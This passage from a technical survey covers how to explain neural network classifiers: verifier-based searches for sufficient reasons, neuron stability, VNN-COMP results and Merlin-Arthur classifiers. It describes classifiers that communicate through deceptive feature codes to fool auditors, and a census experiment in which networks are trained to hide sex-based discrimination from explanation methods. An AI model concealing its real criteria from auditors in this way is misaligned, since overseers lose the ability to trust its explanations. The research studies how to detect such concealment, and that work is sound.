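Wäldchen, who helped to develop the heuristic, reports in *Hardness of Deceptive Certificate Selection* (2023) that its explanations for some images were artefacts. He blames inexact modelling of the values that the free inputs would take given the fixed ones. An image made of a few original pixels surrounded by noise is unlike anything in the training data, and the search can exploit how the network responds to it. For example, the search could pick pixels from an evenly dark wall that together form the outline of a bird. Those pixels might then pass a relevance test that fills the rest of the image with noise, although the photograph contains no bird.

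Better completions would remove some artefacts, but they would not show whether a set is close to the minimum size. Any relevant set gives only an upper bound on the minimum. If a search finds 2,000 relevant inputs in a photograph, the smallest relevant set might have 1,900 inputs or 19. Beating seven other methods does not show that a search gets close to the minimum, because all of the methods could be far from it.

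Finding a small set does not show that an instance is easy either. In the ten-variable example, every classifier built from a satisfiable formula has a relevant set of at most 70 inputs out of 19,672. The hard part is finding such a set or, when the formula is unsatisfiable, proving that none exists. The heuristic stops at a local minimum, so it can miss a much smaller set, and its output would not show that it had.

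### Searching with a verifier

Proof-based searches look for sufficient reasons. They use a verifier, which takes a network and a set of free inputs and checks whether any change to those inputs alters the class. The verifier either proves that no change does, finds a counterexample, or runs out of time. Most explanation methods let each free input vary only within a small distance, called the radius, of its original value.

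The simple removal procedure then works on neural networks. It starts with every input fixed and frees one at a time. If the verifier proves that the class cannot change, the input stays free. If the verifier finds a counterexample, the procedure fixes the input again. An MNIST image takes 784 queries, and the result is subset-minimal if the verifier answers all of them. Implementations usually start with the inputs that affect the output least, since those are most likely to stay free.

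Counterexamples can also provide a lower bound on the size of sufficient reasons, which heuristics do not. If changing only the inputs in some group can alter the class, every sufficient reason must include at least one input from that group. If no two of 30 such groups share an input, every sufficient reason must have at least 30 inputs.

We can use the same idea to search for minimum-size sets. We keep a list of groups of inputs that can alter the class, and find the smallest set that includes an input from each group. If the verifier finds a counterexample to this set, we add a new group to the list and repeat. If it proves the set correct, the set has minimum size, because no smaller set includes an input from every group. The number of rounds can grow exponentially, and each round requires solving a set cover problem as well as a verification query.

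*Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* (2026) extends neural additive models with terms that combine several inputs. Finding a minimum-size sufficient reason for these models is NP^coNP-hard, even when each term combines at most a fixed number of inputs. The paper's method therefore relies on both a verifier and an optimisation solver.

### Stable and unstable neurons

A verifier's running time depends largely on the number of unstable neurons, which are on for some allowed inputs and off for others. Suppose two inputs, x₁ and x₂, can each vary between 0 and 1. The neuron ReLU(2x₁ − x₂ + 3) is stable because 2x₁ − x₂ + 3 is always between 2 and 5, which keeps the neuron on. The neuron ReLU(x₁ − x₂) is unstable because x₁ − x₂ can be anywhere from −1 to 1.

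If every neuron is stable, the network is a linear function in the region, and a verifier can calculate its extreme values directly. Each unstable neuron splits the problem into a case where it is on and a case where it is off. An activation pattern specifies which neurons are on and which are off, and the network is linear within each pattern. Checking one pattern takes polynomial time, but u unstable neurons can produce up to 2^u patterns, which is 1,024 for 10 neurons and about a trillion for 40.

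Restricting the number of unstable neurons, u, therefore guarantees a bound on the running time. Checking a sufficient reason is fixed-parameter tractable in u, and with one check per input, we can find a subset-minimal sufficient reason in time 2^u times a polynomial. Modern verifiers are usually faster because they use branch and bound. They first calculate rough limits on the output and split on a neuron only if those limits do not settle the question, so many branches end before the verifier has split on every unstable neuron.

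Many of the 2^u patterns may also be impossible. Boris Hanin and David Rolnick showed in 2019 that a randomly initialised ReLU network has, on average, no more patterns than roughly its number of neurons raised to the power of its number of inputs. In their experiments, the count stayed close to this limit during training. For a network with 300 neurons and five inputs, the limit is about 2 trillion, while the number of conceivable patterns is 2^300, or about 10^90. For a network with 1,000 neurons and 784 inputs, the limit far exceeds 2^1,000, so it rules out no patterns. The result explains why networks with few inputs are easier to verify, but it is of little use for networks that take images as input.

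When a region has no unstable neurons, checking a set is easy, but finding the smallest set can still be hard. With two classes, we can find it by ranking the inputs by their largest possible effect, as for any linear classifier. With three classes, freeing an input can reduce the predicted class's lead over each of the other two, and it may reduce one lead slightly and the other a lot. Freeing as many inputs as possible without eliminating either lead is a knapsack problem with two limits. This problem is NP-hard if the weights can have many digits, but dynamic programming solves it efficiently when they are small integers.

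### Training for stability

Instability belongs to the way a network is wired and not only to the function it computes. Relusplitter, a tool described in Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, takes a network and destabilises its stable neurons without changing what the network computes. The same property then becomes harder to verify. One way to do this uses the identity

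z = c + ReLU(z − c) − ReLU(c − z)

If z is the output of a neuron that is always on, and c lies inside z's range, the two new neurons are both unstable, but the sufficient reasons for every output stay the same. A verifier may therefore be slow because the network is wired awkwardly, and its running time may be a poor measure of how complicated the explanation is.

Training can also make networks easier to verify. In 2019, Kai Xiao, Vincent Tjeng and colleagues added a training penalty for neurons whose totals could be either positive or negative within the region. They found that sparser weights alone made some intractable verification problems tractable, and that the penalty sped up verification by a further 4 to 13 times. Another approach, interval bound propagation, calculates a range for every neuron during training and penalises the network if the resulting output ranges allow a wrong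 class. The competition includes both networks trained this way and conventionally trained ones.

Networks built for verification can be much less accurate than ordinary ones. The competition's two vision transformers, for example, have only two or three layers and reach 60% and 62% accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. Their developers made them shallow and narrow because transformers are hard to verify, and trained them mainly on adversarially altered images. The low accuracy comes from the small size and the training together, so it does not measure how much accuracy is lost by making a network stable alone.

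### Merging neurons

Another way to speed up a proof is to run it on a smaller network. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (Bassan, Elboher et al., 2025) does this by merging neurons that behave similarly in the region. Suppose three neurons always have outputs between 0.9 and 1, and a neuron in the next layer adds them with weights 2, 1 and −1. Together they contribute between 1.7 and 2.1. The method can delete all three and add this range to that neuron's bias.

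The smaller network, called an abstraction, outputs a range for each class that always contains the original network's score. If the lowest score for the winning class is above the highest score for every other class, the fixed inputs are sufficient for the original network too.

If the ranges overlap, the method cannot yet tell whether the input can be left out of the explanation, so it looks for a counterexample and runs it on the original network. If the class changes, the input has to stay in the explanation. If it does not, the abstraction was too coarse, and the method restores some of the merged neurons and tries again, a step called refinement. The first abstraction keeps 10% of the neurons, and each refinement adds another 10% until the method can decide or has restored the original network.

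Bassan and colleagues tested this on three image classifiers. The MNIST network has seven hidden layers of 200 neurons each, and the CIFAR-10 network has about 4 million weights. The third recognises German traffic signs from the GTSRB dataset with 85% accuracy. In the table, time is the average for a complete explanation, and size is the average number of fixed pixels when the search stops at the time limit.

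| | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | GTSRB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixels in the image | 784 | 1,024 | 1,024 |
| Radius | 0.01 | 0.001 | 0.01 |
| Time, original network only | 208 s | 1,838 s | 23,504 s |
| Time, with merging | 122 s | 1,181 s | 10,235 s |
| Time limit for the sizes below | 100 s | 1,000 s | 10,000 s |
| Size, original network only | 409 | 449 | 502 |
| Size, with merging | 204 | 308 | 231 |

Without a time limit, both methods reach the same subset-minimal set, but merging reaches it faster. With a time limit, merging gives smaller sets because the search processes more pixels.

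For a large share of the pixels, a coarse network with only a fraction of the neurons was enough to determine whether the pixel belonged in the explanation. This suggests that near a real image, much of a trained network's detail doesn't affect the class. On MNIST, starting with a small network and refining it gave explanations of 204 pixels on average, smaller than at any of the three fixed levels of detail tested. Abstractions fixed at 10% of the neurons averaged 507 pixels because their ranges were too wide. The average was 286 at 50%, and it rose to 373 at 90% because the queries took longer.

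The same experiments show how much extra time certainty takes. Anchors took about half a second per digit, but only 25% of its explanations were sufficient reasons, even within the small radius, and only 3% were on CIFAR-10. Anchors is designed to find explanations that are sufficient with high probability rather than certainty, so these explanations may still have been good relevant sets.

### When the verifier runs out of time

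When a query about an input times out, the removal procedure has to keep that input. De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, illustrate this with a small network that classifies tumours from nine features. Testing the features in order, the verifier proves that features 1 to 5 and 8 can be free, finds a counterexample for feature 6, and times out on features 7 and 9. The explanation therefore consists of features 6, 7 and 9, although 7 and 9 may not be needed.

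Their alternative labels feature 7 "unknown" and leaves it free in later queries. Because more of the input can change, the verifier now finds counterexamples for features 8 and 9. The result separates features 6, 8 and 9, for which the verifier found a change of class, from feature 7, which remains unresolved. The first group is more informative, but fixing only those features does not guarantee the class, because nothing has been proved about feature 7. The label of feature 8 also depends on feature 7, since the verifier had proved that feature 8 could be free when feature 7 was fixed.

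The distinction matters more on larger networks. For a digit classifier with about 230,000 ReLUs and a radius of 0.25, the standard explanation covered so much of the image that it was of little use. Far fewer pixels had counterexamples, and these showed how the digit could turn into another one. De Palma and colleagues also made the search faster by freeing several inputs in one query and reusing the case splits from earlier proofs. But they report that explanations with a proof of subset-minimality are hard to obtain beyond networks with tens of nonlinear neurons or few inputs. Bassan and colleagues explained larger networks, but used a far smaller radius.

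### How large the networks can be

The annual competition VNN-COMP is the best record of what verifiers can handle. In 2025 the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 2,575 queries in the main track, 1,493 with a proof and 1,082 with a counterexample. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) reports that α,β-CROWN won again in 2026 against 12 other tools. Second place went to vibecheck, which two researchers at Stony Brook University built in two months with the coding agent Claude Code.

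The 2026 benchmarks range from networks with a few hundred parameters to VGG-16 with 138 million:

| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Queries | Average time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | 13,000 | 5 | 186 | 2 minutes |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| Tiny ImageNet photographs | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 200 | 100 seconds |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 20 minutes |

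Verifiers may not be able to answer every query about a network in the benchmark. Some of the VGG-16 queries, for example, let only a single pixel change. The selection of queries also makes it hard to judge how difficult typical ones are. For the vision transformers, the benchmark's organisers removed images for which an attack succeeded or a basic method quickly found a proof, so the remaining ones are harder than average.

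An explanation also takes many queries. If every query ran to the competition's time limit, one query per pixel would take 3.6 days for a Tiny ImageNet photograph and almost two years for a VGG-16 photograph. Many queries would finish much sooner, and freeing pixels in batches would require fewer queries. But later queries tend to be harder, because more pixels are free and more neurons are unstable. In November 2026, *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* still listed the failure of verifiers to scale to state-of-the-art networks as a limitation.

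The proofs also have a practical weakness, because verifiers usually reason about exact numbers while computers round. In 2025 the organisers found counterexamples that changed the output on one machine but not on another. They fixed the software that checks counterexamples for 2026, but Ladner and colleagues note that cases very close to a boundary can still depend on rounding.

### What a small radius leaves out

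Most of these guarantees cover only inputs close to the original. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a radius of 0.01 is about two and a half of the 255 steps between black and white. The radius of 0.001 for CIFAR-10 is about a quarter of one step, so the region contains no other image that an ordinary image file could store. Bassan and colleagues chose this radius because the network was not very robust. Even within that region, the explanations averaged 308 of 1,024 pixels when the search reached its time limit.

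A set that is sufficient for all values of the free inputs is also sufficient within a small radius, but the reverse need not hold. The smallest sufficient reason for all values is therefore at least as large as the smallest one within the radius. The 308 pixels are not a lower bound on either size, because a search that runs out of time may leave unnecessary pixels in the set, and even a completed search guarantees only a subset-minimal set, which may not be the smallest.

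Some benchmarks cover every possible input, but for much smaller problems. The networks in one group certify the safety of control systems across their whole range of states, and have only two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters. Another group encodes random satisfiability formulas with up to 100 variables as ReLU networks, to test whether verifiers give correct answers.

A small radius also weakens the comparison between trained networks and the hard cases, because it makes the hard cases easier too. In the ten-variable classifier, each variable is a conjunction of seven copies, all equal to 1 in the explained input. If every copy can fall only to 0.99, the neuron that computes the variable stays between 0.93 and 1. No variable comes near false, so the search doesn't have to determine which settings satisfy the formula. A trained network could therefore allow fast proofs within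 such a radius and still be as hard to explain as the hand-wired ones when its free inputs can take any value.

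## Correlated features and classifiers trained to show their evidence

Developers can train a classifier that must show its relevant inputs with every answer, instead of searching for those inputs in a finished network. Stephan Wäldchen, who was first author on the 2021 hardness result, took this approach with new co-authors in *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma et al., 2024). They proved a lower bound on how informative the shown inputs are. The bound depends on a property of the data that they call asymmetric feature correlation (AFC), so it is an attempt to supply the kind of data-based condition that the 2021 paper did not name.

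Their method is consistent with the hardness result because they train the classifier with a heuristic that is not guaranteed to work, then measure on test data whether it did. Developers do the same with ordinary networks when they check accuracy after training.

### Merlin, Morgana and Arthur

The design comes from interactive proofs, in which an untrusted prover tries to convince a verifier. A feature, in this setting, is a set of inputs together with their values, such as a patch of pixels. The classifier has three parts, and each can be a neural network:

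- Merlin sees the whole input and selects a feature to help Arthur find the right class.
- Morgana also sees the whole input, but selects a feature to make Arthur choose a wrong class.
- Arthur sees one feature, without knowing who selected it, and answers with a class or "don't know".

Arthur sees only the feature, so the feature always determines his answer, but it may have nothing to do with the class. Suppose the images show boats or islands, and sea and sky appear equally often in both. Merlin could select a patch of sea for every boat and a patch of sky for every island. Arthur could learn this code and classify every image correctly, although neither patch distinguishes a boat from an island. High accuracy would not reveal that the information comes from Merlin's choice of patch.

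Morgana makes the code fail by selecting the sky in an image of a boat, so that Arthur wrongly answers "island". Training penalises this mistake, so Arthur learns to answer "don't know" to both sea and sky. Merlin then has to select something that Morgana cannot find in images of the other class, such as part of the boat.

### What can be measured

Completeness is the share of inputs that Arthur classifies correctly from Merlin's feature. Soundness is the share of inputs on which Morgana fails to make Arthur choose a wrong class, including those where Arthur answers "don't know". Anyone with a test set can measure both.

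The quantity of interest is precision. The precision of a feature is the share of all inputs containing it that belong to the same class as the input it came from. Merlin's average precision is

Pr(M) = average over y of P( c(x) = c(y) | x contains M(y) )

where c is the true class and M(y) is the feature that Merlin selects from y. This is the definition of relevance under conditioning, with the true class in place of the network's output. With two equally common classes, a precision of 0.5 means that the feature is uninformative.

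Precision is usually impossible to measure directly, because a feature large enough to indicate the class rarely occurs twice in the same dataset. Modelling the conditional distribution instead introduces its own errors. Wäldchen and colleagues therefore wanted to derive precision from completeness and soundness.

### Fish and fruit

High completeness and soundness do not always imply high precision. Their counterexample is a dataset with six different fish, six different fruits and 14 images:

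| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Six images | one fish each | one fruit each |
| One image | all six fruits | all six fish |

Merlin selects a fish for class A and a fruit for class B whenever the image contains one, and Arthur answers A when shown a fish and B when shown a fruit. This fails only on the two crowded images, which are also the only ones Morgana can exploit, so completeness and soundness are both 6/7, or about 86%. But each fish and each fruit appears in one image of each class, so the precision of every feature is 0.5. With 100 fish and 100 fruits, completeness and soundness would rise to 99%, but precision would stay at 0.5.

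The strategy works because the fish are informative as a group but not individually. An image containing any fish at all is six times as likely to be in class A as in class B. An image containing one particular fish is equally likely to be in either. AFC measures this discrepancy. For a set of features F and one feature z in it, the ratio is

κ(z, F) = P( x contains z | x is in the other class and contains something from F ) / P( x contains z | x is in the class itself and contains something from F )

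For a particular fish and class A, the numerator is 1, because the only image in class B with any fish contains all of them. The denominator is 1/6, so the ratio is 6. To get the AFC, written κ, we take the highest ratio of any feature in each input of the class, average these ratios over the inputs, and choose the class and the set F that make the average largest. In the fish and fruit example, κ is 6.

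A first theorem avoids AFC by leaving out part of the data. If Merlin's strategy allows Arthur to fail on only a small share of inputs, even against a perfect Morgana, then Merlin's features completely determine the class on some subset containing all the other inputs. In the example, removing the two crowded images leaves every fish in class A and every fruit in class B. But those two images alone lower the precision on the full dataset from 1 to 0.5, so a guarantee for the full dataset has to account for AFC.

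### The precision bound

The main theorem of Wäldchen and colleagues applies to two classes and is

Pr(M) ≥ 1 − ε_c − (κ ε_s / α) / (1 − ε_c + κ ε_s / (α B))

It has five quantities:

- ε_c is the share of inputs on which Merlin fails to get the right answer from Arthur, taken from the class where this share is higher.
- ε_s is the share on which Morgana fools Arthur, again from the worse class.
- κ is the AFC.
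- B is the class imbalance, the size of the larger class divided by the size of the smaller one.
- α is Morgana's relative success rate, which compares how often Morgana and Merlin succeed on inputs that contain one of Merlin's convincing features.

For equal classes and α = 1, the proof starts with the set of all features that Merlin uses to convince Arthur of class A. At least a fraction 1 − ε_c of class A inputs contain one of these features. At most a fraction ε_s of class B inputs do, because Morgana could use any of the features to fool Arthur. So if an input contains one of them, the odds that it belongs to class B are at most ε_s / (1 − ε_c). For a single feature, the odds can be up to κ times higher on average. Converting these odds to a probability and adding ε_c for the inputs on which Merlin fails gives the bound.

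If both error rates are 5%, the odds for the group are 1 to 19. With an AFC of 10, the odds for a single feature become 10 to 19, which is a probability of 10/29, or about 0.345. Adding 0.05 gives 0.395, so precision is at least about 0.61.

| AFC | Inputs on which Morgana fools Arthur | Precision is at least |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 0.90 |
| 10 | 5% | 0.61 |
| 100 | 5% | 0.11 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 0.90 |
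| 100 | 0.05% | 0.90 |

When both classes are equally common, the class of an input contains one bit of information. A precision of 0.90 guarantees that a feature carries at least 0.53 bits about the class on average, while a precision of 0.61 guarantees only about 0.03 bits.

With 1,000 test inputs in each class, either error rate could be up to 4.7 percentage points higher than measured because of sampling error, at 95% confidence. Allowing for that lowers the guarantee at an AFC of 10 from 0.61 to 0.39, which is worse than guessing.

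A weak Morgana has the same effect as a high AFC, since halving α changes the bound as much as doubling κ. Wäldchen and colleagues give an extreme case. Each image in one class has only a few nonzero pixels, whose values add up to a fixed sum. The other class contains copies of these images in which many more pixels are nonzero. Merlin only has to select all the nonzero pixels of a sparse image. Morgana would have to find the same pixels among the others in a copy, which means choosing numbers that add up to a given sum, an NP-hard problem. Arthur then classifies perfectly from features that occur equally often in both classes. Wäldchen and colleagues expect such cases to be rare in real data if Morgana uses an algorithm at least as powerful as Merlin's.

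Morgana can be perfect on small tables because a computer can try every possible set of entries. A census record with 14 entries, for example, has only 3,432 sets of seven.

### Why AFC is hard to estimate

Wäldchen and colleagues proved that AFC is never higher than the largest number of features in any input. If the features are square patches of 7 by 7 pixels, an image of 28 by 28 pixels contains 484 of them. With a completeness error of 5%, this limit alone guarantees a precision of 0.90 only if Morgana succeeds on at most about one input in 10,000. Confirming that rate would take roughly 29,000 test inputs per class with no successes. If any set of pixels can be a feature, the limit grows to 2^d for d pixels and is useless.

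Measuring AFC directly would make the theorem unnecessary, because calculating the ratio κ(z, F) requires knowing how often a feature occurs in each class, and that is enough to calculate the feature's precision. AFC therefore helps only if some other argument shows that it is small. Wäldchen and colleagues offer no such argument for real data. They assume that κ and 1/α are small constants, and write that bounding AFC is not possible for most real-world datasets.

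### Digits and census records

They tested the assumption on MNIST digits, where small features recur often enough to estimate their precision. In one example, 13 images shared the feature Merlin selected from a 4, and all were 4s. In another, 16 images shared a feature from a 2, and all were 2s. For the digit pairs 2/4 and 6/9, the calculated bound was always below the measured precision. It was close for large features but dropped sharply for very small ones, partly because Arthur tended to stop identifying one of the two classes.

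This is consistent with a small AFC but doesn't measure it, because AFC is a maximum over all sets of features and the experiment shows only that Merlin did not settle on a bad set for these digits.

A test with the digits 1 to 5 confirmed that Morgana is necessary. Without Morgana, Merlin and Arthur learned to communicate through uninformative features, and the error rate stayed low. With Morgana included and Arthur fooled less than 5% of the time, they stopped doing this, and the error rate rose when Merlin could select only a few pixels.

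The census experiment simulates a company that wants to hire only men and to hide this. Merlin may select one entry from a person's record, and Arthur has to determine the person's sex. A penalty discourages Merlin from selecting the entry "sex" itself.

| Soundness required | Penalty | What Merlin selects | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | sex | the discrimination works openly |
| none | 3.5 | education for men, working hours for women | the discrimination works and stays hidden |
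| at least 90% | 3.5 | sex | the discrimination works but is visible |
| at least 90% | 10 | other entries | accuracy falls to 45% |

In the second row, Merlin and Arthur use a code like the sea and sky one. Requiring soundness rules out this code, so the company has to reveal the criterion or stop discriminating. For comparison, the researchers trained ordinary networks to hide the same criterion from six common explanation methods. These networks determined a person's sex with about 98% accuracy, but none of the methods strongly highlighted the entry for sex.

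The researchers had removed the entries for marital status and relationship because both correlate strongly with sex. When they restored these entries, Merlin mostly selected "relationship", and Arthur reached 71% despite the higher penalty. This is consistent with the theory, since the entry is informative about sex. The guarantee is about information and does not settle whether using a correlated entry counts as discrimination.

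### Larger images

Selecting pixels works much worse on harder datasets. In *Neural Concept Verifier*, Turan, Asadulla and colleagues (2025) trained the pixel version on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes of small photographs, and on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. They compared it with an ordinary network and a version that selects concepts.

| | CIFAR-100: completeness | CIFAR-100: soundness | ImageNet: completeness | ImageNet: soundness |
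|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network (accuracy) | 81.5% | – | 76.0% | – |
| Merlin selects pixels | 15.3% | 96.3% | 35.1% | 99.7% |
| Merlin selects concepts | 83.3% | 99.99% | 67.0% | 99.9% |

The soundness of the pixel version shows little on its own, because an Arthur that always answered "don't know" would reach 100%.

In the concept version, the image-text model CLIP scores how well an image matches each entry in a fixed vocabulary, and Merlin selects 32 of these scores. This makes the explanation easier to read and the training more manageable. But every score depends on the whole image, so the explanation no longer identifies which pixels mattered, and it doesn't show how CLIP computed the scores.

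Turan and colleagues also found a limit to what Morgana can do about misleading correlations. They used computer-generated scenes in which, during training, an irrelevant property such as a grey cube always accompanied a class. They then tested the classifiers on scenes without this link to measure how much each relied on it. When the link held throughout the training data, accuracy fell by 5.2 percentage points for the Merlin-Arthur version and by 3.7 for a comparable classifier without Morgana. After they added 105 training images without the link, the drops were 2.3 and 4.3 points. Morgana needs at least a few images that break a correlation, whether between a class and a grey cube or between boats and water, because otherwise there is nothing to fool Arthur with.

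Turan and colleagues write that neither AFC nor the relative success rate can in general be estimated from data. They use the theorem to motivate their design but do not calculate the bound in their experiments. No one seems to have published a measurement of AFC on realistic images yet.

### Is deception hard to learn?

If AFC cannot be measured, it may be enough to show that Merlin and Arthur could not exploit it. Wäldchen (2023) considered the case where they collude to use features of the lowest possible precision while keeping completeness and soundness above set levels, and proved that finding their best strategy is NP-hard.

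The proof uses the densest-subgraph problem, which asks for the k points of a graph with the most lines between them. It includes the clique problem as a special case. The dataset is built from the graph in three steps:

1. For each point, create one example outside the class.
2. For each line, create two examples inside the class and an honest feature that only these two contain. Its precision is 1.
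3. For each line, also create a deceptive feature, which the same two examples contain along with the two outside examples for the ends of the line. Its precision is 1/2.

The completeness requirement is so strict that Arthur has to accept every feature Merlin uses. The soundness requirement lets Morgana fool Arthur on at most k outside examples. Merlin therefore wants as many deceptive features as possible that together involve only k points. These features correspond to the lines of the densest subgraph.

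Approximating the best deception is also hard, under a further assumption called the Dense-vs-Random conjecture. This is the conjecture that, for certain sizes and densities, no fast algorithm can distinguish a random graph from one with an unusually dense part hidden inside it. If it is true, no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a deception within a factor of m^(1/8 − ε) of the best, for any ε above 0, where m is the number of available features. In a second version, Merlin and Arthur fix how uninformative the features must be and try to minimise the chance that an auditor catches them. The factor for this version is m^(1/4 − ε), under a stronger conjecture about hypergraphs, which are graphs whose lines can join more than two points.

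The conjecture remains unproved and apparently unrefuted. *A Note on Approximability of Densest At-Least-k-Subgraph* (2026) still bases its results on assumptions that such problems are hard. *An n^(0.3+ε)-Approximation for Steiner k-Forest* (October 2026) relies on the conjecture for a hardness result. It also cites evidence that Sum-of-Squares, a powerful general family of optimisation methods, cannot rule out a hidden dense part in a purely random graph.

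Even if the conjecture is true, the protection is weak. Ignoring constants, m^(1/8) is only about 5.6 for a million features. Wäldchen points out that the worst possible share of misleading evidence can be about m times what one would infer from the measured error rates. The theorem makes it hard to get within a factor of 5.6 of that worst case, but much milder deception could still be easy and do considerable harm.

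He also stresses that the result covers only the worst case and does not rule out deception in practice. Training a classifier is also NP-hard in the worst case, yet it routinely succeeds. The hope that real networks are easier to explain than the hardness theorems suggest likewise assumes that real cases can be easier than the worst case, so it would be inconsistent to assume that this never helps a deceiver. Wäldchen suggests proving hardness for average cases and studying which features occur together in real datasets. A separate obstacle to deception is that a code learned on training data also has to work on the test data.

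### Networks that output their own sufficient reasons

Bassan, Eliav and Gur (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly!*, train a single network to give both an answer and an explanation. Their method, sufficient subset training, makes the network propose a set of inputs as follows:

1. The network outputs a class and a number between 0 and 1 for every input. Inputs with a number of at least 0.5 form the explanation.
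2. The method keeps those inputs, changes the others, and runs the network again.
3. Training minimises the sum of three penalties: one for a wrong class, one for a different class on the second run, and one for large numbers in the explanation, which keeps the set small.

In step 2, the method can set the free inputs to a fixed value, draw them at random, or let an attack search within a small radius for changes to them that alter the class. The table gives the results for the attack with a radius of 0.12.

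| | Share of pixels in the explanation | Explanations that passed the test | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.4% | 99.3% | +0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | 13.0% | 90.4% | −1.96% |
| ImageNet | 0.46% | 80.9% | −4.7% |

An MNIST explanation contains about 11 of 784 pixels and takes around a millionth of a second to compute. On ImageNet, Anchors was more reliable, with 88.9% of its explanations passing, but it used 20% of the pixels and took about two minutes per image.

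For film reviews, the explanations were much larger. When a mask token replaced the rest of the text, they contained 29% of the text and passed the corresponding test 98% of the time. When random tokens replaced the rest, they contained 50% and passed 96% of the time. Accuracy fell by less than 1%.

Bassan and colleagues tested these explanations with an attack, which can miss ways to change the class, so they did not prove the explanations sufficient. On MNIST, 97.5% of the explanations from Anchors passed the attack test, but in the earlier experiments with a verifier only 25% were sufficient, even within a much smaller radius. The networks differed, so the attack's misses may not account for the whole gap. Building a set by removing pixels takes 784 verifier queries, but checking a proposed set takes only one, so a verifier might be able to prove sufficiency for small networks trained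 this way. Training encourages small sets but does not guarantee minimal ones.

The small radius also makes the 11 pixels less informative than they seem. Training exposes the network to attacks on almost every pixel, much like ordinary adversarial training. If this training made the network completely robust within the radius, even an empty set of pixels would be sufficient.

Random replacement is a harder test, because it turns the rest of the image into noise. Under this test, the MNIST explanations shrank to 0.65% of the image, or about five pixels, and 99.1% of them passed. So few pixels suggest that the network may be using a code. For example, it could mark each digit by keeping black pixels in a particular place, which it could recognise among the noise. These pixels would determine the network's output but reveal little about the digit's shape. The training has no Morgana to discourage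 such codes, and Wäldchen and colleagues argue that designers of self-explaining networks need to show how they avoid them.

### Networks already in use

Both approaches produce a new classifier, so they do not explain an existing network. A hospital that wants to know why its current network flagged a scan would learn only how a replacement classifies the same scan. The replacement may be less accurate, and it may rely on different evidence even when it gives the same answer.

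The Merlin-Arthur theorem offers an indirect way to study an existing network. It holds for any division of the data into two classes, so we could use the network's outputs as the classes. The precision of a feature would then be its relevance to the network's output under conditioning, and completeness and soundness would give a lower bound on the average precision. The bound would still depend on the unknown AFC. It would also share the weakness of conditioning, because a boat could count as evidence for a network that responds only to water.

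A redesigned classifier can offer stronger guarantees if its structure is simple enough. The additive models with interactions in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?* are more accurate than standard neural additive models, and a verifier can prove that their explanations are sufficient and minimal. However, these models also have to replace the network someone wanted to explain.

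## How training passes structure from data to networks

To explain networks already in use, researchers would need a theorem showing that if data have a certain structure, and a network learns them by a certain training method, then an efficient algorithm can find small relevant sets for the network's outputs. Nobody has proved such a theorem. Several mathematical models of structure in data exist, and for some of them researchers have proved that networks can learn the structure. Those proofs cover predicting the right class on real examples, but not what a trained network does when most of its inputs are random.

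### Data with few dimensions

According to the manifold hypothesis, real images lie on or near a surface with far fewer dimensions than there are pixels. Melamed, Yehudai and Vardi (2023) measured this for flat surfaces in *Adversarial Examples Exist in Two-Layer ReLU Networks for Low Dimensional Linear Subspaces*. They found that 95% of the variation lies in 153 of 784 directions for MNIST digits and in 216 of 3,072 for CIFAR-10 photographs.

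Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, proved that learning stays hard even when the data lie on a low-dimensional surface of bounded curvature. Learning becomes feasible if the surface also has a limited volume, because a simple method can then interpolate between training examples.

The hypothesis implies little about relevant sets. Suppose the digits filled a flat surface of 153 dimensions in general position. Any 153 pixels would then determine all the others, so under conditioning every set of 153 pixels would be a sufficient reason for every output. Such sets would be no more informative than an identity number in a table of people. If the free pixels are random instead, the surface does not limit the size of a relevant set, because a network could start by computing an image's position on the surface, and each of the 153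 coordinates might depend on all 784 pixels.

### Functions built from small parts

Tomaso Poggio and his co-authors look for structure in the function to be learned. In *Position*, Danhofer, D'Ascenzo and colleagues (2025) call a function of d inputs compositionally sparse if it is a composition of at most polynomially many smaller functions, each with at most a small constant number of inputs. The three-input circuit (x₁ AND x₂) OR (NOT x₃) qualifies because each of its gates has at most two inputs.

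Deep networks can approximate such functions with far fewer weights than shallow networks. To reach an error of ε on a function of d inputs, a network with one hidden layer may need about ε^(−d) weights, while a deep network that mirrors the composition needs about dε^(−2). For ten inputs and an error of 0.1, that is ten billion weights versus one thousand, ignoring constants.

However, almost every function of practical interest is compositionally sparse. Poggio (2025) argues in *Efficient Turing Computability, Compositionally Sparse DAGs, and Neural Approximation* that this is true of any function a computer can evaluate in polynomial time, because we can unroll the computation into a circuit of small gates. The hard classifiers in the approximation theorem are also circuits of small gates, so a network that copied a compositionally sparse function exactly could be as hard to explain as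 any other.

Compositional sparsity does not guarantee learning either. Danhofer and colleagues cite a 1986 proof that, if secure one-way functions exist, no efficient algorithm can learn every circuit of polynomial size from examples. Learning becomes easier when the training data also include the intermediate results.

### Hierarchies

The random hierarchy model is more restrictive. It generates data from a class label by repeated substitution, much as a grammar generates sentences. At each of L levels, the model replaces every symbol with one of m equally likely synonyms, which are patches of s symbols from the next vocabulary. No patch can come from two different symbols, so anyone who knows the rules can work back from the d = s^L inputs to the class.

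*How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) introduced the model and found that the number of examples deep networks need to learn it grows only polynomially with d. This is possible because synonyms have the same correlation with the class, so the network can group patches by that correlation, treat each group as a symbol, and repeat the process one level up.

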